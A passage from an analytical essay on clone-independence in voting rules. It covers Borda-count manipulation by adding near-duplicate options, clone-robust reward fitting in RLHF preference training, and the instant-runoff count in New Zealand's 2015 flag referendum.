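The sizes do limit teaming. However many copies the drafter adds, together they can't take up more room than B originally had, so B can never gain more than 100 points. But it needs only 60. B's average score across its versions stays at 30, so the repair protects A against a typical version of B, but the drafter needs only the best version to win.

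MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say that their argument works equally well if the parts divide the size unevenly. This is true of tied copies, but when everyone ranks B′ below B, a drafter can make B win with a single copy by assigning B′ more than 60 percent of the shared size.

### Choosing the sizes

Somebody has to decide how large each option is. In *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, a reply to MacAskill's "Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem", Tarsney (2019) sees no clear way to do this naturally. He argues that the result would probably still depend, implausibly, on irrelevant facts about the situation.

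In Sophie's case, flicking the switch wins if all three options are the same size, but doing nothing wins if flicking is more than one and a half times as large as each of the others. If size depended on how many positions the lever could end up in, a different lever might change what Sophie ought to do.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider a "Broad" version of the Borda count that scores each option against every conceivable option, whether or not it is available. A drafter could then add or remove copies without changing any score. But no one could rank every conceivable option, or estimate what proportion of them fall below a given one. The authors therefore tentatively lean toward a "Narrow" version that measures only the available options, since people can at least roughly judge what those are.

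A rough judgment of the sizes may be good enough for one person making a decision. In a public vote on idealization procedures, each camp would want its own estimate, and a drafter who could no longer add near-duplicates to the menu could adjust the sizes instead.

Tarsney proposes replacing the Borda count with the McKelvey uncovered set, a method that compares options in pairs and keeps every option that no other defeats in a particularly strong sense. It is a Condorcet method, but he argues that it mostly avoids MacAskill's objection to such methods.

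In the interview with Muehlhauser, MacAskill suggests that candidates in an ordinary election could be measured by how much of the political spectrum they occupy. But he prefers the Schulze method to the Borda count for actual votes, because the Schulze method is independent of clones without any measure and is much less vulnerable to strategic voting. His case for the Borda count depends on voters that cannot lie, so it gives little support to using the rule when the public votes on idealization procedures.

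### Which options a drafter can make win

In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011) study which losing options a manipulator could turn into winners by adding clones, given a set of ballots and a voting rule. They assume that every voter ranks the clones of an option next to each other, but that the manipulator can't control the order within each group. The answer therefore depends on whether the plan must work for every possible order or for at least one. A tie for first place counts as a win.

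| Rule | Options that can win if voters order the clones helpfully | Options that can win however voters order them |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Any with at least one first place | None |
| Two-round runoff | Any with two first places, and some with one | None |
| Maximin | Any, unless all voters prefer the same rival to it | None |
| Borda count | Any, unless all voters prefer the same rival to it | Some |
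| Copeland (odd number of voters) | Any that no rival "covers" | Any that no rival "covers" |
| Veto (fewest last places wins) | Any | Any |

Under veto, the drafter only has to list more versions of C than there are voters who rank C last. Eighty of the 100 invented voters rank C last, so if the menu has 81 versions of C, at least one version is last on no ballot.

The two-round runoff can fail almost as badly. Elkind and colleagues give an example with 17 voters, where eight put one option first and nine put it last. That option reaches the second round and loses. But if two clones of it get four first places each and the three rivals get three each, both clones reach the second round, so one of them must win. C can win the same way with the 100 voters if the options are two versions of C with 10 first places each, five versions of A with nine each, and four versions of B with no more than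 nine each.

Maximin has a similar weakness in theory. A drafter could make B win by adding three versions of A that beat one another in a circle. About a third of the voters would have to rank them A1, A2, A3, another third A2, A3, A1, and the rest A3, A1, A2. Each version would then lose to another by about 67 to 33. B would lose to each version by only 65 to 35, so B would win.

Voters are unlikely to produce such circles by accident. Elkind and colleagues generated random rankings and looked for an extreme pattern in which every clone loses to another on all but at most one ballot. The pattern appeared once in a million trials with five voters and 20 clones, and never with seven voters. Plurality is much easier to exploit when voters rank the clones at random. If a drafter adds enough clones of the stronger options, very likely no two voters will put the same clone first, so a weak option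 with only one first-place vote can tie for the win.

The researchers give a simple method for calculating how many extra copies an option needs under the Borda count, for a drafter who expects everyone to rank the copies in the same order. For each rival that is ahead, the drafter divides the rival's lead by the number of voters who prefer the drafter's option to that rival, and rounds up. The largest result is the number of copies needed. B trails A by 30 points and 35 voters prefer it to A, so B needs one copy. C trails A by 105 points and only 20 voters prefer it to A, so C needs six. With six slightly worse copies of C added, C wins with 640 points to A's 625 and B's 595, even though 80 voters rank it below both A and B.

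If a drafter can't predict how voters will order the copies, copying a third option may be safer. In another of their examples, three voters rank four options *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*, and one ranks them *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*. Option *a* wins with 9 points to 8 for *c*. All four voters rank *c* above *b*, but only three rank *a* above *b*, so *c* gains one point on *a* with each extra version of *b*. Two extra versions make *c* the winner by 16 to 15, however the voters order the versions of *b* among themselves. This is crowding, because the copies of *b* change which other option wins even though *b* loses on both menus.

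Option X covers option Y if X beats Y and every option that Y beats. (With an even number of voters, every option that beats X must also beat Y.) Under Copeland's method, a covered option cannot win through cloning, even though the method is not independent of clones in general. On the invented ballots, A beats both B and C and so covers them both, which means that adding clones cannot make either one win.

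### How hard it is to find a plan

Elkind and colleagues also studied how much computation a manipulator needs. If the manipulator can count on a helpful order, a computer can quickly find the cheapest plan under plurality, the two-round runoff, veto and maximin, even if some clones cost more than others. The same is true of the Borda count if every clone costs the same, but if costs vary, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. Under Copeland's method, the problem is NP-hard even when all clones cost the same.

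The problem is also NP-hard, even when clones are free, under rules that give each voter a fixed number of equal votes, if that number is two or more. The researchers give the example of a camera competition in which everyone names two favorites. If 60 percent of customers prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and the rest have the reverse order, everyone votes for Nikon and it wins. If Sony enters a second model, its supporters can give both their votes to Sony cameras, and one of those wins.

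These difficulties do little to protect a vote on idealization procedures, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as elections grow large, and a menu may start with only three or four procedures. Extra versions of a text all take about the same small effort to write, so a drafter adding them under the Borda count usually faces the easy version of the problem, and predicting the ballots is harder than doing the arithmetic.

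### Why no points system escapes

Changing the points doesn't solve the problem. A scoring rule gives each position on the ballot a fixed number of points for a given number of options. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer prove in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* that no such rule is independent of clones, unless it gives every position the same points and so always produces a complete tie.

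They think this matters more for plans than for politicians, since a charismatic candidate is hard to copy. In their example, a robot must cross a shallow stream. It can walk to a bridge or put on rain boots and wade. Wading becomes two plans if someone lists "left boot first" and "right boot first" separately.

Their proof starts with the middle of the ballot. Suppose two neighboring positions, neither first nor last, earn different points. One can construct ballots on which two options, *c* and *d*, tie for the win. A third option then gets a clone, which on one ballot pushes *c* down from the position worth more points to the one worth fewer, while leaving *d* where it was. This breaks the tie, although no voter has changed their mind about *c* and *d*. Extra ballots that favor *c* and *d* equally keep every other option from winning.

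To avoid this, a rule would have to give all the middle positions the same points, so that only first and last places could affect the result. The proof can then usually use ballots on which every option appears equally often in every position, so all the options tie. If two clones replace one option, and voters divide evenly on their order, each clone gets half as many first and last places as each of the other options, so its score differs from theirs and the tie breaks.

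That argument fails if a first place earns exactly as many points as a last place loses, because the two cancel out. The proof then uses two options that split all the first places equally and are never last. Cloning one of them divides its first places between it and its clone, so the other option wins alone.

Freeman and colleagues show that removing options one at a time and repeating a plurality count after each removal, as instant-runoff voting does, produces a rule that is independent of clones, but doing the same with a Borda count does not.

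## Duplicate answers in AI preference training

Companies that train chatbots already combine people's judgments with something close to a Borda count, although they rarely describe it as voting. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Many annotators do this for many pairs, and a computer then fits a reward function, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual fit assumes that an annotator prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability

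$$\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}$$

Equal scores give *x* a 50 percent chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent. The computer calculates the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, with a small penalty on extreme scores so that a solution always exists. Further training then pushes the chatbot toward answers with high scores.

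### How the fit becomes a Borda count

The formula describes one person who is sometimes inconsistent, but real annotators disagree with one another. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) ask what happens to that disagreement when the formula is fitted to everyone's choices, regardless of who made them. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which hurts the students who need it.

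They proved that the fitted scores rank answers by average win rate. An answer's win rate against another answer is the share of annotators who prefer it, and the average is taken over all the answers on the list. The average win rate is a Borda score on a different scale, because a Borda score adds up the same head-to-head tallies. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and spread evenly over all pairs, and that each answer can receive any score.

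Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an equation that shows why. With *m* answers on the list, the best fit satisfies the following for every answer *x*:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} p(x \succ y) \;=\; \lambda\, r(x) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y}\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}$$

The left side is the observed average win rate, where *p* is the share of annotators who prefer *x* to *y*. The right side is the average win rate that the scores predict, plus a penalty term with strength λ. Since the right side rises with *r*(*x*), an answer with a higher win rate must also have a higher score. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, June 2026) traces the equation without the penalty to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

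Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that two chatbot answers may often be very similar, whereas restaurants are rarely clones of each other, and that the Borda count "badly violates" independence of clones. One of their proposals is to have a jury rank the answers, then combine the rankings with an openly chosen voting rule before fitting any rewards. Developers could then choose a rule that is independent of clones.

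Duplicate answers can cause problems in preference training even if nobody adds them deliberately. Halpern and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answers tend to cluster around a few common responses, so one substantive answer may appear in many paraphrases and another in only a few. The number of paraphrases reflects how the chatbot samples its answers as much as what people want. The set of answers also shifts during training because, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, the model changes while developers are still collecting data.

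### A copy of the losing answer

Procaccia and colleagues use an example with three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, to prove that duplicates can change the scores. Forty percent of annotators rank them in that order, 30 percent prefer *c*, then *a*, then *b*, and 30 percent prefer *b*, then *c*, then *a*. Each annotator picks their favorite over their second choice ten times out of eleven. The table shows how often each answer wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

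| Answer | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Total | Total with a copy of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| *b* | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| *c* | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Answer *a* scores highest at first. Adding an exact copy of *c* repeats *c*'s column, which adds 0.64 to *b* but only 0.45 to *a*, so *b* overtakes *a*. This is crowding, because *c* comes last on both menus.

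Duplicate answers can reverse the ranking of two other answers only because annotators disagree. If all annotators shared one set of underlying scores, the better of the two would do better against every opponent, so it would rank higher whichever other answers were included. A reversal becomes possible when a single scale is fitted to groups of people with different preferences.

Independence of clones protects only the winner, but RLHF uses every score. Procaccia and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, robustness to approximate clones. A method has it if, for any list of answers and any tolerance δ, however small, there is a distance ε such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one has only small effects:

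1. The new answer and the existing one receive scores that differ by at most δ.
2. No score of an answer already on the list moves by more than δ.

They apply this only when the recorded win rates match those of the whole population, because with less data the system can still learn something from comparisons with a near-copy. The standard fit fails, since in the example the copy of *c* changes the order of *a* and *b* even at distance zero.

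A developer could fix this example by merging exact copies before training, but a chatbot seldom writes the same text twice. A more typical near-duplicate replaces an adjective with a synonym.

Even small changes in the scores can matter in further training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this training multiplies an answer's probability by e raised to the product of its score and a strength setting. If that setting is 20, a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the higher-scoring answer's probability to the lower-scoring one's by about seven.

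### Weighting answers by the space around them

To repair the fit, Procaccia and colleagues treat every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers are close together. Each listed answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other listed answer. They then multiply each comparison in the fit by the weights of the two answers, so a win over an answer in a crowded area counts for less. These weights resemble MacAskill's sizes for options, except that a computer calculates them from the distances.

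They illustrate the weights with a square with sides of length 1. Answers start at three of its corners, and then a near-duplicate of the top right answer appears slightly to the left of that answer.

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.34 |
| Bottom right (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Top right (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Near-duplicate (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

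The boundary between the two top answers is halfway between them, at 0.95. The original keeps only a strip 0.05 wide and 0.5 high, with an area of 0.025. The near-duplicate takes over most of the rest. Together the two have a weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone, so the other answers lose only a little.

In the earlier example, if *c* and its copy each have half of *c*'s original weight, together they count as one opponent again, and *a* returns to first place.

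Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones as long as annotators' opinions change gradually across the space of answers. If the listed answers are spread evenly, the weighted and standard fits are identical. One can also read the weighted fit as an estimate of what the standard fit would give if annotators had compared every possible answer, with each listed answer representing the unlisted ones near it. That is close to the "Broad" Borda count that MacAskill and his co-authors considered.

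Robustness keeps the scores stable but doesn't make them correct. The same researchers prove that no method can reliably recover a population's average reward from comparisons like these. Suppose annotators pick *b* over *a* two times in three. This could happen if everyone mildly prefers *b*, or if half of them prefer *b* overwhelmingly and the other half mildly prefer *a*. The average reward for *b* is much higher in the second case, but the comparisons are the same.

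### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues tried both fits on a single request, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini model wrote short descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then played three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
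| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The researchers built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they drew the topics of each comparison's two descriptions at random from food, art and romance. For the second, they added "restaurants" as a near-duplicate of food, which raised the share of descriptions about eating from a third to a half. The annotators' tastes stayed the same. A second OpenAI model turned each description into a high-dimensional vector, and small neural networks learned the scores.

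With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted fit, the averages barely changed between the datasets. The researchers had to choose which region of the space counted as possible answers, and the weighted fit put romance first in both datasets for each of the two regions they tried.

This result is predictable from the tastes in the table. If the annotators follow them exactly, romance beats art by 70 to 30, art beats food by 70 to 30, and food beats romance by 60 to 40. Each extra description of food therefore helps art more than romance. The researchers gave the annotators the same circular preferences as in their three-answer proof, with romance as *a*, art as *b* and food as *c*.

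The experiment shows that the effect also occurs with neural networks and real text, but it gives little evidence of how often. The researchers used a language model in place of people, tested only one request, and created both the disagreement and the duplicates themselves. They acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide so sharply by topic, and they draw no conclusion about how common clones are in practice. The theorem also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas each description in the experiment appeared in only one comparison. The researchers suggest that developers could first group similar answers, which would give each group more comparisons.

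### Slight preferences and obvious defects

Sharing out an option's size does not fully prevent teaming on ranked ballots, as the invented voters showed. The theorem avoids this problem because of what it assumes about annotators. If two answers are nearly identical, an annotator's scores for them are nearly equal, and the formula predicts an almost random choice. A score difference of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring answer only a 52.5 percent chance of being chosen. The original therefore wins about half of its comparisons with the copy and gains almost no advantage from it.

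A ranked ballot has no such protection, because it records which of two options a voter prefers but not how strongly. All 100 invented voters rank B above its slightly worse copy B′, even though they hardly care about the difference. Annotators may do the same when a defect is trivial but obvious. If two answers differ only in one spelling mistake, most people would presumably pick the clean one, and this near-unanimous choice would produce a large gap in the fitted estimates of quality.

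In that case the theorem no longer applies, and weighting by distance has the same weakness as MacAskill's sizes. Unequal weights make the manipulation easier. In the square, the newcomer took 94 percent of the weight it shared with the original, and B′ needs only roughly 60 percent for B to win with a single copy. A drafter who could choose where B′ lies in the space might therefore need only one copy.

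Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to these weights because answers close to each other can receive very different weights, and because the weights jump when two answers coincide. The square shows both problems. If the new answer is a distance *t* to the left of the original in the top right corner, the original's weight is *t*/4, which shrinks toward zero as *t* does. When the two coincide, they split the region evenly, and the original's weight jumps to 0.1875. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also warn that someone could add near-copies to reduce an original's weight.

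They construct alternative weights that avoid both problems for points in Euclidean space, but they have to drop another attractive requirement, that a tight cluster keep almost the same total weight however many members it has. Suppose a cluster of three points has half the total weight and lies far from a fourth point. If the three form an equilateral triangle, each gets a sixth by symmetry. If two of them almost coincide, that pair counts as one point within the cluster, so the third point gets a quarter and the other two get an eighth each. The third point then has twice the weight of each neighbor, however small the cluster is. Their alternative gives near neighbors similar weights and requires only that a new clone leave the weights of distant points almost unchanged.

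### Near-identical models in a ranking

Public chatbot rankings often use the same kind of data as RLHF. A visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and picks one. A similar fit then turns the votes into scores. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* in the three-answer example are models, and the developer of *c* enters a second, almost identical version. If every pair of models is compared equally often, *b* overtakes *a*, although neither has changed.

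A developer can also benefit from entering several versions of its own model. Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of ten near-identical entries will usually score higher than a single entry would. This advantage would exist under other scoring rules too.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer mostly study a different kind of duplication, in benchmarks that combine many tests into one score. Each test acts as a voter and each model as a candidate, so two similar tests in effect give an extra ballot to the models that do well on them. They also describe a method that compares models through an imaginary game. One player picks a model, the other picks a test, and the second player's best strategy determines the weights of the tests. Exact copies of a model do not affect the result. Berriaud and Wattenhofer call such guarantees very brittle, because they fail once a copy differs even slightly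 from the original. This limits their use for chatbots, whose versions usually differ at least a little.

Maximal lotteries, which researchers have used to train and evaluate AI systems, have the same limitation. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that, on average, no other lottery beats it by majority vote. Halpern and colleagues report that exact clones don't affect it, but that approximate clones can, however close they are. For instance, if there are only two answers and 50.1 percent of people prefer the first, that answer gets all the probability. This is harmless when the two answers are nearly identical, but it violates the requirement that near-duplicates be treated alike.

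Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers and discard the size of the majority as noise. This unintentionally changes the voting rule, so the fitted model ranks answers by Copeland's method, which is also vulnerable to crowding.

### What would count as close?

To apply distance-based weights to a vote on idealization procedures, someone would have to define the distance between two procedures. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave this choice to whoever uses their weights. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that the weighted fit reduces the need to find duplicates, but developers must instead decide when two answers count as close.

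The easiest option is to compare the texts, as in the Paris experiment. But that would place the two procedures that differ only in their sentence about a Last Judge close together, while a frightened voter would have very different opinions of them, which the theorem assumes cannot happen.

Comparing the settings requires choosing a scale. Measured in years, 50 and 100 years of reflection are closer together than 100 and 200, but measured by ratio, the two gaps are equal. Someone would also have to decide how many years of reflection count as much as an extra package of information. Some procedures have no settings in common. C, for example, only corrects factual errors, so it has no length of reflection.

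A third possibility is to compare the verdicts that the procedures would reach on a list of test questions. This seems closest to what most voters would care about, but no one can run the procedures before the vote, so the distances would depend on predictions. They would also depend on who wrote the questions. For example, versions of A with 50 and 100 years of reflection might agree about medicine and disagree about animals. Some voters may also care about the process itself, and prefer B because it brings people together, even if A would reach the same verdicts.

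Whoever sets the distances may be able to choose the winner. In the three-answer example, *a* wins with equal weights, *b* wins if *c* has half the total weight and the others a quarter each, and *c* wins if *a* has 80 percent and the others 10 percent each. On the original menu of A, B and C, A wins under any positive weights because it does at least as well as B and C against every opponent. The power to set distances matters most when majority preferences form a cycle, or when a drafter has already added versions that everyone ranks in the same order.

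The weights also depend on which unproposed procedures count as possible, and someone would have to decide that. An unusual procedure with no near neighbors among the proposals could receive a large weight because the space includes many similar procedures that nobody has proposed. The counters could avoid all these choices by measuring closeness from the ballots, for example by how often voters rank two options side by side, but then nobody would know the weights until after the vote.

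## New Zealand's 2015 flag referendum: similar designs under instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting protects similar options without anyone having to measure how similar they are. Voters rank the options. Each round of counting eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers each of its ballots to the next choice, until one option wins. New Zealand used this rule in 2015, under the name Preferential Voting, to choose a possible new flag. Two of the five designs on the ballot came from the same designer and differed mainly in the color of one panel.

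### How five designs reached the ballot

The government planned two postal referendums. Voters would rank the alternative designs in the first, then choose between the winner and the existing flag in the second.

A 12-person panel led by Professor John Burrows drew up the shortlist. The panel cut 10,292 public suggestions to 40 and then to four, according to The Independent's *New Zealand announces final four designs for proposed new flag*. At the end of August, the Flag Consideration Panel (2015) asked the responsible minister to take the four designs to Cabinet, after checking that there were no legal barriers to using them.

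Three of the four designs showed a silver fern, which has long been a national emblem. The panel's press release, which appears in Scoop's *Images, Video* (2015), credits the black and white fern to Alofi Kanter, the other two ferns to Kyle Lockwood, and the fourth design, a koru, to Andrew Fyfe. A koru is a spiral from Maori art that resembles a fern frond.

Burrows defended the three fern designs in a press report on the campaign site Silver Fern Flag. He said the panel chose the strongest designs rather than taking the easy approach of picking four different symbols. Tideman, too, objected to allowing only one option of each kind. RNZ (2015) reported that the prime minister, John Key, said he favored Lockwood's two designs. Listing a favorite twice would be risky under plurality, but under instant-runoff voting it neither helps nor hurts as long as every voter ranks the two side by side.

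Many people disliked the shortlist, and a social media campaign took up Red Peak, an abstract design by Aaron Dustin that the panel had longlisted but not shortlisted. Green MP Gareth Hughes tried to introduce a bill to add it, but the New Zealand First party blocked him. SunLive reported that the government then made a deal with the Greens and took over the bill, and that only New Zealand First voted against it. The *New Zealand Flag Referendums Amendment Act 2015* changed "4 alternative flag designs" to "5". It went through all its stages on 23 September, less than two months before voting opened.

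### Two ferns, one changed word

Some voters, including blind voters, could have the ballot read to them over the telephone or in person, so each design needed an official description. In the New Zealand Government's *New Zealand Flag Referendums (First Flag Referendum) Amendment Order 2015*, the descriptions of Lockwood's two designs differ by a single word. Both designs have a white fern with four red stars to its right on a blue background, but the panel to the left of the fern is red in one and black in the other. The technical specifications also give the two designs slightly different shades of blue.

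These two designs, here called the red fern and the black fern, look like clones, but whether they were depends on how voters ranked them, as with Lines 1 and 2 in Sweden. Someone who wanted black, the color of the national rugby jersey, on the flag might have ranked the black fern first and the red fern last.

### The count

The Electoral Commission's *First Referendum on the New Zealand Flag* (2015) gives the total for each design at every stage:

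| Design | First preferences | After the koru leaves | After Kanter's fern leaves | After Red Peak leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black fern | 559,587 | 564,660 | 613,159 | 670,790 |
| Red fern | 580,241 | 584,442 | 607,070 | 655,466 |
| Red Peak | 122,152 | 134,561 | 149,321 | – |
| Kanter's fern | 78,925 | 98,595 | – | – |
| Koru | 52,710 | – | – | – |
| Ballots with no usable choice left | – | 11,357 | 24,065 | 67,359 |

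The red fern led on first preferences by 20,654 votes but lost to the black fern by 15,324 in the final count. It fell behind when Kanter's fern was eliminated, because 48,499 of that flag's ballots went to the black fern and only 22,628 to the red. Pundit's *Brief notes on the first flag referendum* points out that the red fern would have won if voters had ticked only one flag, and suggests that people who liked one flag with black in it also favoured black in their later choices.

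The transfers from the koru fit that explanation. When it was eliminated, about 37 percent of its ballots went to Kanter's fern, the other black-and-white design, and only 18 percent went to Lockwood's two ferns combined. The three ferns also did not form a clone set. When Kanter's fern was eliminated, 14,760 of its ballots went to Red Peak, so those voters had ranked Red Peak below Kanter's fern and above both of Lockwood's.

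Lockwood's two designs together had 82 percent of first preferences, and each had more than four times as many as Red Peak. One of them would also have won under plurality if people had marked the same first choices, so the referendum doesn't show instant-runoff voting saving similar designs from defeat by vote-splitting. It does show that the voting rule can decide which of two near-duplicates wins.

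The gap was so small that minor details of the ballot could also have decided the result. The Electoral Commission drew the order of the designs by lot and used it on every ballot paper, with the black fern as option A and the red fern as option E. If being listed first led even 0.6 percent of the voters in the final count to prefer the black fern, it changed the result.

Voters could not choose the existing flag on this ballot. The Electoral Commission's *Official result of the first referendum on the New Zealand flag* (2015) reports 149,747 informal votes (papers without a clear first preference). These made up 9.68 percent of all votes and outnumbered Red Peak's first preferences. The Otago Daily Times' *Results out in flag referendum* gives protest votes as the likely cause.

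In March 2016, the existing flag beat the black fern by 1,208,702 votes to 921,876, or 56.6 percent to 43.2, according to the Electoral Commission's *Official result of the second referendum on the New Zealand flag* (2016). The red fern would probably have lost too. Curia's *UMR Flag Poll October 2015* (2015) summarizes an online poll of 1,000 people in which 36 percent preferred the red fern to the existing flag and 35 percent preferred the black. In the same poll, the red fern narrowly beat the black, so the poll did not correctly predict which version would win.

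### Why adding a version changes nothing

Tideman proves that instant-runoff voting is independent of clones, apart from ties. Suppose a drafter replaces one option with several clones.

1. At the first count, the clones share the first places that the single option would have had. Every other option has as many as before.
2. The first option to leave is therefore either a clone or the option that would have left anyway. If the single option would have come last, some clone now comes last, since no clone can have more votes than the single option had.
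3. When a clone leaves and others remain, all its ballots pass to other clones, because no voter ranks an outside option between them. When an outside option leaves, any ballot that would have gone to the single option goes to one of the clones.
4. Once only one clone is left, it holds every ballot that the single option would have held. From then on, the two counts are the same.

Freeman and colleagues extend the argument from the winner to the whole order of finish, if one looks only at the highest-placed clone.

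On the three-option menu of the 100 invented voters, C leaves first with 20 votes, all of which pass to A. A then beats B by 65 to 35. On the menu with two versions of A, the count has one more stage:

| Option | First count | After C leaves | After A1 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 23 | 23 | – |
| A2 | 22 | 42 | 65 |
| B | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| C | 20 | – | – |

The final count is the same, with A2 in A's place. B, which wins on this menu under plurality, gains nothing from the split.

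But voters prefer A1 to A2 by 58 to 42, and a rule with composition consistency would choose A1. A1 loses because the count never compares it with A2 alone. C's 20 ballots transfer to A2 and put it ahead of A1, which is then eliminated while the 35 voters who prefer it to A2 are still counted for B. In New Zealand, both of Lockwood's ferns reached the last count, so that count compared them directly on every ballot that ranked either one.

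### When a tie breaks the guarantee

New Zealand's rules show why the proof has to exclude ties. The *New Zealand Flag Referendums Act 2015* let an option win once it had half the votes still in the count. If two options had exactly half each, the one that had been ahead at the earliest count where their totals differed would win.

Suppose 15 of C's 20 hypothetical voters preferred B to A. With a single version of A, the last count is tied at 50 to 50, and A wins because it led B by 45 to 35 in the first count. With two versions, B wins as soon as C is eliminated, because B then has 50 votes while A1 and A2 split the other 50.

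Tideman's remedy is to follow the count through every possible way of breaking each tie and note which options could win. A voter is then chosen at random, and whichever of those options that voter ranks highest wins. He admits this would be impractical without a computer. The method would rarely matter with more than a million ballots, but a small assembly choosing an idealization procedure could easily produce a tie.

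### Voters who stop ranking

Incomplete rankings are a bigger practical problem. Tideman's proof assumes that every voter ranks every option, but New Zealanders could rank as many or as few flags as they wanted, as the Electoral Commission's *2015 and 2016 Referendums on the New Zealand Flag Overview* explains.

Suppose C's 20 invented voters rank only C. With a single version of A, their ballots drop out when C is eliminated, and A beats B by 45 to 35. With two versions, A2 has the fewest votes after C is gone, 22, and is eliminated next. A1 has 23 votes and needs at least 12 of A2's to match B's 35. If fewer than 12 of A2's voters ranked A1, B wins, even though it would have lost to a single version of A.

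The theorem still holds, but its guarantee doesn't apply here. A ballot that lists only A2 leaves A1 tied with B and C, and Tideman's definition of clones rules out such ties. A drafter who wants to hurt A therefore needs only some of A's supporters to stop after ranking one version.

In this electorate, the drafter also needs C's 20 voters to rank only C. If they all rank the other options too, A2 has 42 votes before A1 is eliminated, and beats B even if nobody who put A1 first ranked A2. If A's supporters all rank both versions, it doesn't matter whether C's voters rank other options, because A's 45 votes end up together either way.

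The 2015 figures give some idea of how often voters stop ranking before the end of the list. Of those who put the koru first, 21.5 percent had no usable second choice. When Red Peak was eliminated, 29 percent of the ballots then counted for it had no usable preference for either of Lockwood's ferns. If a fifth of the hypothetical voters in each group ranked only their first choice, A2 would still beat B by about 56 to 35.

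These rates come from voters who preferred the less popular designs. Testing whether the red and black ferns were clones would require knowing how many of the red fern's voters also ranked the black fern, and vice versa. The count never used that information because both designs remained until the end. The later choices on 1.14 million ballots, 82 percent of those with a clear first preference, had no effect on the result and do not appear in the published table.

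Nobody can now recover the voters' complete rankings. The economist Eric Crampton asked the Electoral Commission to publish how many voters gave each possible ranking. *flag cycles* (Crampton, 2015) quotes the Commission's reply that the law did not permit this. Parliament had listed the totals to announce, and counts of complete rankings were not among them. It also required the Clerk of the House to keep the voting papers sealed for six months and then destroy them, unless a court or the House ordered otherwise.

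Before the last count, 67,359 ballots had dropped out, more than four times the winning margin. The black fern won with 50.6 percent of the remaining votes, but only 48.1 percent of all votes with a clear first preference. The red fern would have won only if about 61 percent of the voters whose ballots dropped out had preferred it. That seems unlikely, because the ballots that transferred to one of Lockwood's designs favored the black fern by about 60 to 40.

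Some ballots may have dropped out of the count because the voter saw two designs as equal. The Act invalidated any number a voter used twice, along with every lower choice on the same paper. Someone who put Red Peak first and marked both of Lockwood's ferns "2" therefore had no usable second choice, although they preferred either fern to the rest. The published figures don't separate these papers from those of voters who deliberately stopped ranking.

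The same rule could do more damage in a vote on idealization procedures. Few people will carefully rank 80 versions of one text, and those who care least about the differences have the most reason to give several versions the same number. Requiring complete rankings would restore the assumption behind the proof, but many voters would then number the versions arbitrarily or spoil their ballots by mistake.

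### A compromise that leaves too early

Even with complete rankings, instant-runoff voting has two faults that Tideman calls serious shortcomings. It can reject a Condorcet winner, and an option can lose because some voters move it up their ballots. The split menu has already shown the first fault on a small scale, since A1 is the Condorcet winner and A2 wins. The fault matters more when the rejected option is a different kind of procedure. Both faults appear in a different electorate of 100:

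| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 26 | C | A | B |

Here C, which corrects only factual errors, is a compromise that the other two camps both rank second. It beats A by 61 to 39 and B by 65 to 35 in head-to-head contests. But C has the fewest first-choice votes, so instant-runoff voting eliminates it first, and A then beats B by 65 to 35. If A and C had been the only options, C would have won. A drafter who favors A can therefore help it by adding B, although B is not a clone of either option.

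If ten of B's supporters move A from last place to first, A has 49 first-place votes, C still has 26, and B has only 25. Those ten extra votes make A lose, because B is now eliminated instead of C, B's remaining ballots pass to C, and C wins by 51 to 49.

Crampton worried that instant-runoff voting could eliminate a flag that was everyone's strong second choice but few people's first. He wanted the full rankings to check whether the referendum had rejected a Condorcet winner in this way, and proposed electing any Condorcet winner before eliminating options.

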